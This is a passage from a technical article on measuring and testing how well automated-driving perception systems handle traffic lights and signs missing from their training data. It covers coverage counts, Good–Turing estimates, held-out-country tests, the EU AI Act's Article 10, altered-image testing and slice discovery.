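| Shade and lighting | 16 | 4 |
| Shade and technology | 8 | 2 |
| Arrangement and arrow | 9 | 3 |
| Arrangement and lighting | 12 | 4 |
| Arrangement and technology | 6 | 2 |
| Arrow and lighting | 12 | 12 |
| Arrow and technology | 6 | 6 |
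| Lighting and technology | 8 | 8 |
| **Total** | **101** | **45** |

The developer can reach 45 of 101 pairs, or 45%. Coverage is higher for single values, at 11 of 16 (69%), and lower for larger groups, at 85 of 314 triples (27%) and 24 of 288 full combinations (8%). All these figures are for the same images, so a coverage percentage means little unless the developer also states the group size.

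The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this kind of measure combinatorial coverage. Its researchers developed it for ordinary software, where most of the failures they examined depended on one or two settings and none depended on more than six. That finding is the main reason for stopping at pairs or triples. The reason is weaker for a neural network, whose errors need not come from a faulty line of code that a particular pair of settings triggers.

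Counting pairs takes little work once the labels exist, because a computer can go through the images once and mark each pair it finds. Covering the pairs also takes few images, because every image contains ten pairs. Sixteen well-chosen images are enough to cover all 101 pairs. This is the minimum, because there are 16 pairs of shade and lighting and each image contains only one of them. Sixteen images are too few for training, however. A developer who wants at least 50 examples of every pair needs at least 800 images, compared with 14,400 for 50 examples of every full combination.

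A dataset that covers every pair of variations can still miss a combination of three. For example, it could include horizontal signals at night, green arrows at night and horizontal signals with green arrows, but no horizontal signal with a green arrow at night.

Labelling usually costs more than computing. If a person needs ten seconds to record the attributes of one image, 40,000 images take about 111 hours. Some attributes are also hard to judge from an image. A camera's colour processing can make a green lamp look bluer than it is, and an LED may be hard to tell from a bulb at a distance.

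### Searching for the largest gaps

A list of missing pairs can be long and repetitive. In the example, it has 56 entries, and the list of missing full combinations has 264. Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2019), in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, developed a way to shorten such lists. They describe a group of examples with a pattern that fixes some attributes and leaves the others open, such as "turquoise, any arrangement, any arrow, night, any technology". A pattern is uncovered if the number of examples that match it is below a threshold chosen by the developer.

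The search is for the most general uncovered patterns. In the example, "turquoise at night" is uncovered, but so is "turquoise" with everything else left open, which includes "turquoise at night". If the developer has filmed all 24 reachable combinations often enough, only five patterns remain: the three missing shades and the two missing arrangements. A recording team can act on those five far more easily than on a list of 264.

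Checking every pattern becomes difficult as attributes are added, because the number of patterns multiplies. Each attribute can take any of its values or be left open, so the example has 5 × 4 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 1,200 patterns, which a laptop can check almost instantly. With 20 attributes of two values each, there are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion. The search can skip many of them, because once a pattern has too few examples, every narrower pattern inside it does too. But the number of gaps to report can grow exponentially with the number of attributes, so no method is fast in every case. Finding the smallest set of new examples that would close all the gaps is also computationally hard, so Asudeh and colleagues compute an approximate answer.

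The threshold needs a separate justification. Thirty examples might be plenty for an LED version of a familiar lamp but far too few for a yellow arrow, which covers only a few pixels and has a different meaning. The search applies the same threshold to both unless the developer sets different ones.

Both methods can find a missing combination only if its attributes are on the list. If nobody has listed flashing, data without any flashing signals can score 100%.

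### Estimating what nobody listed

A statistical method can estimate how much remains unseen. It's called the Good–Turing estimate, after I. J. Good, who published it in 1953, and Alan Turing, who devised the idea behind it. Someone records a series of sightings, sorts them into kinds and counts the kinds that occurred exactly once:

chance that the next sighting is of a new kind ≈ (kinds seen once) ÷ (number of sightings)

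Suppose a developer has recorded 10,000 signals, and 12 kinds of signal appeared only once. The chance that the next signal will be of an unrecorded kind is about 12 ÷ 10,000, or 0.12%. If the developer deployed the system without recording more signals, about 1,200 of every million it received would be of unrecorded kinds. Those 1,200 signals might belong to hundreds of different kinds or only a few.

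The formula works because a sighting picked at random from the 10,000 can stand in for the next one. Its kind is missing from the other 9,999 only if that kind occurred once, and the chance of picking such a sighting is 12 in 10,000. The estimate is rough when the count of such sightings is small. Twelve could easily have been 6 or 18 by chance, so the true figure might be nearer 0.06% or 0.18%.

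The estimate also depends on what counts as a sighting. If every video frame counts, then at 15 frames per second, an extremely unusual signal passed once and in view for four seconds adds 60 sightings. No kind of signal would then be "seen once", and the estimate would be zero. Counting each physical signal once avoids this.

The definition of a kind matters just as much. If the people sorting the signals must put each one into one of the 288 combinations above, the formula estimates the share of combinations still to come and leaves out anything else, such as flashing. To learn about unlisted variations, they need an "other" category and a note of what was odd about each signal in it. Two careful teams could sort the same signals differently and get different estimates. For example, a team that counted every scratch on a housing as a difference in kind would find a new kind at almost every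 junction.

A simpler rule applies when one particular kind, or one type of failure, has not occurred at all. If its true rate is p, the chance that n independent sightings include none is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3 ÷ n. The rule of three therefore states that after n sightings with no occurrence, the rate is below 3 ÷ n with 95% confidence. If none of 10,000 signals was a flashing red, fewer than about 300 in a million are likely to be. The same rule applies to a detector that made no mistakes in n independent trials, so showing that its error rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a mistake.

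The rule of three bounds how common a single unseen kind is likely to be, so applying it to many kinds at once can be misleading. A thousand unseen kinds may each be rarer than 300 in a million and still be common together. Good–Turing estimates their combined share.

### How long the tail is

Koopman argues that the central difficulty of automated driving is the combined risk of rare situations. In his view, their distribution has a heavy tail, with so many rare kinds that their total risk is significant even though each one is unlikely to appear in the training data. Recording more data works well only if the tail is short.

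A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a car meets something unusual once every 1,000 miles on average. In the first case, these encounters come from 1,000 kinds of situation, each occurring once per million miles. In the second, they come from a million kinds, each occurring once per billion miles. In both cases, the developer records 10 million miles and trains the system on everything unusual in them.

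| | 1,000 kinds | 1,000,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual encounters recorded | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Share of kinds recorded at least once | more than 99.99% | about 1% |
| Average distance to the next unrecorded kind | about 22 million miles | about 1,010 miles |

The developer has collected the same number of unusual encounters in both cases, but the recording has nearly solved the problem in the first and hardly changed anything in the second. The Good–Turing estimate would distinguish the two because it uses the number of kinds seen exactly once. With 1,000 kinds, probably none or one would have occurred exactly once. With a million, about 9,900 of the 10,000 recorded encounters would be the only one of their kind.

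So a company with good records could measure how heavy its tail is, at least for the roads it already drives on. Koopman gives no such counts, but points out that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars and still rely on remote assistants, who answer driverless vehicles' requests for help from a distance. This indirect evidence fits a heavy tail, but it would also fit a moderate tail and cautious companies. Koopman forecasts that getting the remaining risk low enough is easily a decade away, if it can be done at all. This is an informed judgement that no published count of situations supports or refutes.

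The number of unseen kinds of situation overstates the number of failures, because a system can handle some situations that were missing from its training data. A network that has learned to stop for people in coats, raincoats and costumes may well stop for someone in a costume it has never seen. Only testing can establish the size of the overstatement. A count of encounters can also understate the risk, because it ignores severity. Koopman stresses that rare but severe events matter more than frequent trivial ones, and a single unseen kind could account for most of the harm.

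Koopman's examples also include local customs, which a list of physical attributes tends to omit. In some places, people leave chairs in the street to reserve parking spaces, families walk to worship on Friday evenings, or drivers turning left go ahead of oncoming traffic when the light turns green (the "Pittsburgh left"). In the last case, the signal's lamp, legal meaning and arrangement are all standard, and the variation is in what local drivers do. An engineer could quickly learn about it by asking someone who lives there.

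### A country that nobody sampled

The Good–Turing estimate and the rule of three both assume that future sightings come from the same source as past ones. If the 10,000 signals in the earlier example were all in California, the estimate of 0.12% would apply only to California. Suppose 30% of the signals on a route in Osaka were horizontal with red on the right, and none of the Californian ones were. Then at least 30% of the signals on that route would be of new kinds, which is 250 times the estimate.

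The rule of three fails in the same way. Finding no streetcar arrows among ten thousand Californian traffic signals is good evidence that such arrows are rare in California, but it is no evidence of how common they are in Hiroshima.

Foreign signals are not really part of the tail either, since a few hours of driving in their own country would record many of them. Koopman's pessimism about collecting rare cases hardly applies to these gaps, where the obstacle is that someone has to think of driving there.

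A developer who has filmed in many cities can get some warning of missing kinds of signal by counting cities instead of signals. Suppose a team has recorded 20 cities, and 8 kinds of signal appeared in only one city each. The argument about taking one out at random works here too. A city removed from the 20 would contain, on average, 8 ÷ 20 = 0.4 kinds that none of the others has, so 0.4 is a fair guess for the number of new kinds in a 21st city from the same pool. If all 20 are American, the guess applies only to American cities, but a high figure would at least show that signals vary from place to place.

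The list itself is the dependable protection. If the attributes include "country" or "signal regulations in force", and the operating domain includes Japan, the table has a row for Japan showing zero training examples. As long as someone has made that row, the gap is visible without a statistical estimate.

### Article 10 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to carry out part of this procedure. Under the current text, given on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, they must identify "relevant data gaps or shortcomings that prevent compliance" with the Act and work out how to address them. Their training, validation and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete for the intended purpose. The data must also take account of the geographical setting where the provider intends the system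 to be used, as far as the purpose requires.

The geographical clause would require a provider who sells a system in a new country to consider whether the data suit that country, which estimates from the old data can't show, however good they look. But the text doesn't specify a number of examples or a method of counting them, so two providers could meet very different standards and both argue that their data are "sufficiently representative".

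The article does not yet apply. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that need safety approval under the EU laws in Annex I. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly.

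Cars are a special case because carmakers will not have to comply directly with Article 10 in 2028. The two main EU regulations on approving motor vehicles are in Section B of the list reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I*. The amended Act applies only a few provisions to high-risk systems in Section B products, and Article 10 is not one of them.

Article 10 of the AI Act can still affect driving systems indirectly. The European Commission's *Article 109* page sets out an amendment to one of the vehicle regulations. When the Commission adopts certain detailed approval rules for AI safety components, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "into account", and these include Article 10. The amendment has applied since 27 July 2026. The Commission has yet to write those rules, and that wording leaves it considerable freedom over how strict to make them. For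 now, a company bringing a foreign-trained driving system to Europe has no duty under Article 10 to list the traffic lights missing from its data.

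## Testing a system on a country left out of its training

A held-out-region test estimates how many mistakes a system will make on traffic lights missing from its training data, which a developer can't learn from a list of those lights alone. The developer picks a country for which labelled images exist, removes all of its images from training and uses them only to measure errors. The result is a rough guide to how the system would perform in a country for which the developer has no images.

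### The steps of the test

1. Choose the country to leave out and match its labels to those of the other countries.
2. Remove its images from every source of training data, including collections that cover several countries.
3. Train the system on the rest, and fix settings such as the confidence threshold before looking at any results from the country left out.
4. Score the system on a set of test images from that country.
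5. Train a second system with the country's other images put back, and score it on the same test images.

The fifth step is easy to skip, but it gives the loss from leaving the country out:

loss = score with the country in training − score without it

If the second system labels 94% of the test images correctly and the first labels 88%, the loss is 6 percentage points. Without the second system's score, the developer could only compare the 88% with a score on another country's images, which might be sharper or show easier signs.

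Part of the loss may come from testing in a new city, which brings new streets and often a new camera, rather than from the country itself. Running the same test on a city at home helps show how much. If leaving out Chicago lowers an American system's score by 4 points and leaving out Osaka lowers it by 6, most of the Osaka loss may have nothing to do with Japanese signals. Putting a country back also makes the training set larger, which could raise the score by itself. The developer can check this by removing an equal number of images from other countries.

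One country is a small sample, so developers usually repeat the test with several. But the average loss fairly predicts the loss only for a country similar to those already tested. For example, leaving Belgium out of a mostly European dataset would reveal little about how well the system would work in Japan.

### Matching labels between countries

Two countries' datasets rarely use the same labels, and the way a developer matches them affects the score. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, matched the labels of more than twenty public collections to build TS-1M, a dataset of traffic signs from around the world. They merged categories whose signs agreed in both design and meaning. They separated signs that differed in number, direction, type of vehicle or function, such as "no parking" and "no stopping". They reviewed all 454 resulting categories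 by hand.

Giving signs from different countries the same label can hide a rule gap. In an example of a category description, Zhao and colleagues expand "Speed Limit 40" into a limit of 40 kilometres per hour. On an American sign, it means 40 miles per hour, or about 64 kilometres per hour. If both signs have the label "Speed Limit 40", a network can score 100% while the car drives at the wrong speed. The label "yellow arrow" would hide Japan's streetcar rule in the same way. To catch such errors, the developer has to label what the car should do and test the part of the software that decides it.

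Signs found in only one country are harder to deal with, because removing the country removes every training example of the sign but leaves the sign in the test images. The developer can count those images as errors, drop them or accept a broader label such as "warning". Counting them as errors is closest to what a driver would experience, while dropping them isolates the effect of a changed appearance.

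Zhao and colleagues kept region-specific signs as separate categories but do not specify how they scored them in the held-out tests. The choice could greatly affect the results. Suppose 5% of a country's test images show signs unique to it, and a network labels 94% of the others correctly. The network scores 94% if the developer drops the unique signs, but about 89% if the developer counts them as errors.

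### How leaks spoil the test

A leak is any way information about the left-out country gets into the system before the test. The most common leak is probably a second data source, so removing a Polish dataset is not enough if a worldwide collection also contains photos from Poland. Altered copies are another leak. Developers often add rotated or darkened versions of their images to the training set, and they must remove these along with the originals.

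A developer can also leak information from the held-out country without training on any of its images. If a team tries ten versions of a network and keeps the one that does best on the Polish signs, that version's score on those signs will overstate how well it would do in a country the team has not examined.

Leakage from pretraining is the hardest kind to prevent. Developers of most image networks start with a network that somebody else has already trained on a large general collection, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on data for a particular task. The general collection may contain street photos from anywhere. Zhao and colleagues state that their exclusions apply only to fine-tuning, so the pretraining data may have included some Polish signs. This is most likely for the networks pretrained on photos and captions from the web.

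### The TS-1M results

TS-1M contains 1,267,558 images, of which about 293,000 are altered copies of others. The ordinary test set has 233,611 images and the same mix of categories as the training set. Zhao and colleagues used ten existing datasets as targets for the held-out tests. Nine of them each come from a single country: China, Germany, Iran, Turkey, Poland, Belgium, Russia, Slovenia or the United States. For each of these nine, they removed the target dataset from training, along with images of the same region in all other sources and any altered copies. They then fine-tuned each network again on the remaining images.

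The tenth target, the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset (MTSD), covers many countries. The researchers removed only MTSD from training, so images of the same countries from other sources remained. This target therefore tests a change of dataset more than a change of country.

The study compared 19 networks, but two are enough to show the pattern. ResNet50 is an older network that learns from images alone and has one output for each category. CLIP is a vision-language model, trained on images together with text. It turns the image and each category name into lists of numbers, then picks the name whose list is most similar to the image's.

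The first version of the study, from March 2026, gave higher held-out scores than the revised one:

| | ResNet50 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 92.6% | 95.3% |
| Ten targets, March version | 91.5% | 95.8% |
| Ten targets, revised version | 89.0% | 93.5% |
| Polish signs, March version | 87.6% | 99.3% |
| Polish signs, revised version | 84.6% | 97.2% |

The revised averages are lower than the ordinary scores by 3.6 points for ResNet50 and 1.8 for CLIP, but the new country may not account for all of the difference, because the two tests use different images. The German dataset has only 43 kinds of sign, so although ResNet50 labelled 99.9% of them correctly in the March version, well above its ordinary score, this does not show that unfamiliarity helped. Image quality also affects scores. ResNet50 scored 87.7% on signs smaller than 30 by 30 pixels in the ordinary test set, so a target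 with many distant signs could lower its score by several points without any foreign designs.

The average also gives each image equal weight, so large datasets count for more than small ones. A plain average of ResNet50's ten scores in the March version would be 93.4%, not 91.5%.

The difference in scores between the two versions may be a better guide to the loss. The March version described the ten test sets as independent of the training data, yet the same ten datasets are among the sources of TS-1M. If other images from them stayed in training, the March scores are close to what the fifth step of the test would give. The average loss would then be about 2.5 points for ResNet50 and 2.3 for CLIP. On Polish signs, it would be 3.0 and 2.1 points. These figures are only suggestive, because other settings may also have changed between the versions.

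The average loss is small by either measure, but it would be wrong to assume the same loss for a country with very different signs. If the region removed with the Polish dataset was only Poland, the training data still included German, Belgian and Slovenian signs, and many European countries follow the same international convention on road signs. The training data for a system intended for Japan might not include any country with similar signs.

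### Why CLIP did better

CLIP had the highest score on nine of the ten targets in the revised version. In the March version, Zhao and colleagues treated the link between images and text as a key factor in coping with new regions, but that version's results gave this explanation mixed support. The other three vision-language models averaged between 92.6% and 93.0% on the ten targets, below the 93.5% of ConvNeXt, a newer network that learns from images alone. In the revision, Zhao and colleagues are more careful and note that the networks also differ in design, pretraining data and fine-tuning method.

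Another possible reason is the way unique signs were scored, which is not explained. If no training image shows a certain sign, training only pushes ResNet50's output for that category down, so the network will almost never choose it. CLIP can still match the image to the category's name. ResNet50 misclassified 15.4% of the images of Polish signs, and some of those errors could be on signs that were missing from its training images.

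Without fine-tuning, and given only the names of the 454 categories, CLIP labelled 6.6% of the ordinary test images correctly. That is about 30 times better than guessing, but far too inaccurate to use in a car. Adding a typical driving scene and the traffic rule to each name raised the score only to 9.7%. So CLIP had not simply memorised the signs from the web, although its pretraining may still have helped it learn them from another country's examples.

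Longer descriptions could also make results worse. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with names alone and then tested it with scenes and rules added, its score fell from 95.5% to 67.4%. Using the descriptions in both training and testing gave 95.8%. A developer adapting such a model to a new country by rewriting its text should therefore test the rewritten version first.

How long a held-out test takes depends mostly on the network. On the study's four graphics processors, fine-tuning ResNet50 once takes under four hours, so ten targets take about a day and a half. LLaVA, the largest model in the study, takes roughly ten days per run, or more than three months for all ten. A team with a large model may only have time to test two or three well-chosen countries.

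All these tests used close-up crops of signs, so they did not measure whether a network could find a foreign sign in a street scene. The study also includes a drive along a 1.4-kilometre campus route, where the car's software placed 34 signs on a map, but this demonstration was not a test in a new country.

### Traffic lights on unfamiliar streets

There is less evidence for traffic lights. In *TLD-READY*, Polley, Pavlitska and colleagues (2024) ran a detector trained on DriveU, the dataset from eleven German cities, in a research car in Karlsruhe. This tested the detector on new streets and with a new camera and lens, but still in Germany.

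The detector's mean average precision was 0.61 on DriveU's own test images and 0.28 on 600 labelled images from Karlsruhe. After Polley and colleagues fine-tuned it on images from other drives in the city, it scored 0.959 on the same 600 images. The images were therefore readable, and the detector scored low at first mostly because of what it had not learned.

Yet during the drives its reports of red, yellow and green were almost always right. The contrast arises partly because mean average precision gives every class the same weight, so failing on an arrow missing from the training data lowers the score as much as failing on ordinary red lights. Some Karlsruhe signals have a combined straight-and-right arrow, which is absent from DriveU and the three other datasets in the study, and the detector could not identify it. It also misread distant arrows and reported many traffic lights where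 there were none.

A second program estimated which lights applied to the car's lane, using the arrows painted on the road. It was 96% accurate on DriveU but worked poorly with the new camera. A held-out test of the light detector alone would not have shown this problem.

Polley and colleagues also trained detectors on two American datasets, Bosch's and LISA. Most scored up to 0.95 on images held out from the training recordings, but no more than about 0.65 on the separate images that the datasets' makers had set aside. Neither comparison involved a new country. If a detector can lose this much on new streets at home, a low score abroad is weak evidence that foreign signals are the problem until the developer has also tested it on new streets in its own country.

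### The Tokyo waterfront trials

A system built for local signals gives an idea of what is possible. In Kanazawa University's *Research on the recognition technology required for automated driving technology* (2023), three Japanese universities report on trials around Odaiba and Haneda, on Tokyo's waterfront, from 2019 to 2022. Their car used a digital map to work out where in the camera image each traffic light should be, and searched only there. It recognised blurred arrows partly by their position relative to the main light.

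The researchers evaluated it on 42,603 images with an F-value, which combines precision (the share of reported lights that are correct) and recall (the share of real lights that the system finds):

F = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Within 120 metres the average was 99.0%. That is the distance a car needs to slow gently to a stop from about 55 kilometres per hour. The 99.0% is for junctions, where the car can combine several lights showing the same signal. For single lights the scores were lower:

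| Signal | Each junction | Each light |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| Red | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| Arrow | 98.2% | 90.8% |
| Average | 99.0% | 95.6% |

Arrows had the weakest results, even with local data and a map. They are also the part of a Japanese signal whose rules a foreign system is most likely to be missing, so an average score across all lights would understate that system's problem.

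The remaining errors occurred when other vehicles hid the lights, the lights blended into the background, the scene was dark, or the sun was behind the signal. In simulation, heavy rain also caused errors. Suganuma and Yoneda (2022) report in *Current Status and Issues of Traffic Light Recognition Technology* that most of these failures were brief and hardly affected the decision to enter a junction, because another light was visible or the next images were clearer. They expect real difficulty when a car is waiting at the stop line and sunlight makes every light unreadable. More training images may not help much in that case, because the camera has not captured the signal's state.

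All the signals in the main evaluation were LEDs. Elsewhere, researchers at Kanazawa University found older bulb signals whose lamps all looked lit when sunlight hit them from the front, and sometimes the car could not determine whether to go. The researchers recommend installing several lights at each junction, replacing some bulbs with LEDs, and using signals that also transmit their state by radio.

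The trials show that software can read Japanese signals well with local preparation. They do not measure how well an American or European system would read them without that preparation. Measuring that would require a held-out test with Japan as the target.

### Tesla's release in China

Tesla's launch of city driving assistance in China resembled a held-out test on public roads, but without experimental controls. In late February 2025, the company began sending Chinese owners an update that let their cars follow a navigation route through city streets, change lanes and respond to traffic lights while the driver supervised.

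On an earnings call that January, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had said that China would not let the company send its driving video abroad and that the US government would not let it train the software in China. Tesla had instead used simulation and internet videos of Chinese streets. The training data therefore included some material from China, but Tesla lacked the large supply of video from its own cars that it had at home. Musk called bus lanes one of the biggest challenges, because cars may use them only at certain hours.

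Drivers soon reported cars entering bus and bicycle lanes, turning from straight-only lanes, and running red lights. In March, Tesla dropped "FSD", short for Full Self-Driving, from the product's Chinese name. In November 2025, Musk told shareholders that the software still had only partial approval in China.

Missing data probably explains only some of these errors. When a car drove in a bicycle lane, the system may have misclassified the lane as a narrow car lane, and more Chinese images could well fix that. The bus-lane errors look more like a missing rule, because whether a car may use the lane depends on the time of day. A turn from the wrong lane could come from an outdated map or a late change of route.

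The cause of the red-light errors is the least clear. The software may have missed an unfamiliar signal or obeyed one meant for another lane. But American drivers have reported the same error, and in October 2025 the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation into Tesla's software that covers cars running red lights. Since the error also happens in the US, it can't be attributed to Chinese signals without comparing how often it happens in each country. Drivers' videos can't provide that comparison, because people post the mistakes and not the uneventful trips.

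After the software chooses the wrong lane, a driver who misuses the system by not watching the road may let the mistake lead to a traffic violation or a crash. An investigator needs to record the software's mistake and the driver's inattention separately, because better training data would address only the software's mistake.

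## Altering images and searching for groups of errors

A held-out-region test measures how much accuracy a system loses in a new country but doesn't separate the causes. Osaka and Chicago differ in the shade and order of the lamps, the streets and the weather. An altered-image test changes only one of these in images the developer already has, then checks that the system's output changes, or stays the same, as it should. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing.

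### The two rules

Some alterations leave the signal itself alone. If a tester adds fog to an image of a red light, the light is still red and still in the same place, so the detector should report what it reported before:

output for the altered image = output for the original image

Other alterations change the signal, and the output should change with it. If the tester turns the red light green, "stop" should become "go":

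output for the altered image = output for the original image, with the same change applied

Neither rule needs labelled images, because the tester compares two outputs, so any footage from a car's camera will do. But a detector that misses the same lamp in both images still satisfies both rules. If the images have labels, the tester can alter the label along with the image and count errors in the usual way.

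The rules can also apply to the whole car. *AutoMT* (2025) uses a language model to convert written traffic rules into tests. In one example, the software adds a red light at the roadside as a car approaches a junction, and the car should slow down. Tests like this suit rule gaps. For Japan's streetcar arrow, a tester could add a yellow arrow to film of a car waiting at a red light and check that the car keeps waiting.

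### Twelve alterations and four detectors

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TigAug*, applied the method to traffic lights. They trained four detectors, called YOLOv5, YOLOX, Faster R-CNN and SSD, on each of two American datasets, with 36,265 images from LISA and 10,300 from Bosch. They then altered the test images in twelve ways:

- weather: rain, snow, fog and lens flare
- camera: overexposure, underexposure and motion blur
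- signals: swapping red and green, moving a signal sideways, adding copies of it, rotating it between vertical and horizontal, and shrinking it

The first rule covers the weather and camera alterations, and the second covers the changes to the signals. The second rule takes some care to apply. For example, turning a horizontal signal clockwise makes a left arrow point upwards, so the arrow's label has to become "straight on".

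All four detectors did worse under every alteration. Their mean average precision fell by 39.8% on average, but by very different amounts for different alterations:

| Alteration | Average fall in mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Rotating the signals | 63.9% |
| Motion blur | 63.5% |
| Fog | 50.3% |
| Shrinking the signals | 17.1% |

These percentages are relative to each detector's original score. For instance, YOLOv5's average on LISA fell from 0.615 to 0.422, or 31.4%. The score depends partly on how closely the detector's box fits the labelled one, so a detector that reads a lamp correctly but draws its box loosely loses points. The percentages therefore don't directly measure how often detectors get the colour wrong.

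The rotation result is what one would expect if detectors rely on the position of the lit lamp. But rotation also changes the outline of the housing, which a detector may use to find the signal. To tell these explanations apart, a tester would have to count missed signals separately from misread colours.

Lu and colleagues then retrained the detectors, adding a random fifth of the altered training images for each alteration. Scores on the altered tests rose by 67.5% on average. This is roughly enough to reverse the earlier drop, since a score that falls by 39.8% and then rises by 67.5% ends at about 101% of its original value. The largest gains were on rotated signals, at 210.5% on LISA and 118.7% on Bosch, followed by fog, at 193.5% and 59.6%.

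Retraining on altered images did little harm to scores on unaltered ones. On LISA, three of the detectors gained 1.4% on average and Faster R-CNN lost 3.6%. On Bosch, the same three averaged a 6.4% gain, largely because SSD rose from a very low 0.057 to 0.065, and Faster R-CNN lost 1.3%.

The method also takes little computing time. Altering an image took 0.88 seconds on average, and retraining took about 14 hours for one alteration or 36 hours for all twelve together.

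### What these alterations cannot reveal

The colour alteration only swaps red and green, so it never produces a new shade. It also turns the housing upside down to keep red at the top or on the left. The rotation follows the same convention, so none of the altered images has a horizontal signal with red on the right. A detector could pass all twelve tests and still fail on both differences in appearance that matter most in Japan.

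The gains from retraining are also hard to interpret because Lu and colleagues measured them on the same kinds of alteration they had added to the training set. A detector trained on signals that software has cut out, turned and pasted back may partly learn what pasted signals look like. Results on the unaltered test images can't show whether this happened, because those images come from the same recordings as the training images. Testing on a few hundred photographs of real horizontal signals would be a better check.

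Graduate students spent two person-months checking the altered LISA images and judged 27.9% of them unnatural on average. The share was below 10% for rain, overexposure, underexposure, motion blur and shrinking, but 32% to 56% for the other seven alterations. In many of the unnatural fog and snow images, people couldn't see the traffic light either, so it makes little sense to count a miss as the detector's error. When the researchers removed the unnatural images, the original detectors' scores fell less, so the 39.8% is partly due to bad editing.

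### Moving a green lamp towards blue in steps

A tester who wants to know about bluish lamps can change the hue gradually instead of swapping one colour for another:

1. Choose images with labelled green lamps, say 1,000 of them.
2. Find the lit pixels of each lamp. *AnchorReasoning* has a usable recipe, which takes the pixels inside the signal's outline with a brightness of at least 150 out of 255, or all of them if fewer than ten are that bright.
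3. Set the lamp's average hue to 150 degrees, then 160, and so on up to 200, without changing its brightness. Shift the glow around the lamp as well.
4. Run the detector at each step, and record whether it reports a green light, a light of another colour or nothing.
5. Plot the three shares against hue.

With invented numbers, part of the result might look like this:

| Hue | Green | Another colour | Nothing |
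|---|---|---|---|
| 150° | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| 170° | 96% | 1% | 3% |
| 180° | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| 190° | 60% | 5% | 35% |
| 200° | 20% | 10% | 70% |

This detector works well on slightly bluish lamps but starts to fail badly somewhere between 180 and 190 degrees. The effect on its overall accuracy depends on the hues of real lamps. Suppose someone measures 100 lamps in Osaka and finds 70 near 170 degrees, 20 near 180 and 10 near 190. The detector should then recognise about 0.7 × 96% + 0.2 × 90% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.2% of them, about six percentage points below the 97% it recognises at 150 degrees.

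The editing itself could lower the score, so the tester also needs a control in which the software cuts out each lamp and pastes it back unchanged. If detection drops from 97% to 93% in the control, four points of any drop on the altered images are probably due to the pasting. The measurements in Osaka should come from the car's own camera, since the camera affects the recorded hue.

Dim and bright lamps should have separate curves, because a small shift in hue might not affect detection of a bright lamp but might make the detector fail on a dim one. *VATLD* (2020), a tool for examining traffic-light detectors, let engineers search for the visual features that made one detector unreliable. They found that it was weakest on dark lamps and lamps of ambiguous colour, often because of distance, shade or an obstruction.

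### Images from generators and simulators

Some changes are too complicated for simple editing. For example, replacing a signal on a pole with one that hangs over the road also requires changing its shadow and its reflection in a wet street. AI image editors can make such changes from a written instruction. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) used one to change single details in photographs, and 4,396 of 5,079 edits succeeded. The batch took about 17 hours and cost about 643 yuan, or 0.15 yuan per successful image.

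An editor may also make unrequested changes. If it tints the road as well as the lamp, the tester can't tell which change caused an error. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) checks for such changes automatically by marking the region that the edit should affect, then requiring enough change inside the region and very little outside it.

Image generators have training-data gaps too. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) used an image generator to make pictures of familiar things with unusual features, such as animals with the wrong number of legs, and rejected many of the results. The rejections are consistent with generators favouring familiar features, although some were only for poor quality. A generator trained on few pictures of turquoise "go" lamps may draw an ordinary green one instead.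 The detector would then pass without being tested on turquoise lamps, so testers should measure the hue of the generated lamps.

In a simulator, by contrast, the developer sets the hue directly. Simulators also produce video, which a test of flashing signals needs. But a system may fail in the simulator and not on the road, or the reverse. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey of research on this difference, counts 105 studies on perception, 56 of them about cameras.

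The most direct check is to rebuild simulated scenes in the real world. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) tested a system that describes the inside of a car by recreating 53 rendered scenes in a real vehicle, using a doll for a baby. In 89% of the comparisons, the system was either right about both versions or wrong about both. That is good enough for finding likely problems, but the results differed in about one comparison in nine, so an important failure should be checked with a real photograph before anyone acts on it.

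Realistic appearance is weaker evidence, because a network can respond to differences that people overlook. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026), people gave simulated road scenes an average naturalness score of 3.89, almost the same as the 3.98 for real ones. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) instead compares a network's behaviour on pairs of real and simulated images, using a simulated dataset that copies real drives frame by frame.

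A network can give the same output for a real image and its simulated copy while relying on different parts of the scene. *C-DFF* (2026) also checks for this, and found shifts that a comparison of outputs would not show. Suppose a detector reports "green" for a real signal because of the lamp's colour, but for its simulated copy because of the lamp's position. Changing the hue in the simulator would then have little effect, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the detector tolerates bluer lamps.

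### Grouping errors that have already occurred

All these tests start with a difference that someone has thought of. Slice discovery starts with the errors and looks for what they have in common. A slice is a group of inputs that share a feature, such as horizontal signals at night, and that the developer scores separately. It counts as an error slice if

error in the slice > error over all inputs + a margin the developer chooses

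*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for many later methods. It uses a vision-language model, such as CLIP, to turn images and phrases into lists of numbers. It groups images that have similar lists and the same kind of error, then names each group with the phrase whose list is closest to the group's.

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 cases with a known weak group. In some, they made one kind of example rare in the training data. In others, they introduced a shortcut or wrong labels. Domino found 36% of the weak groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and gave the group's exact name in 35% of cases.

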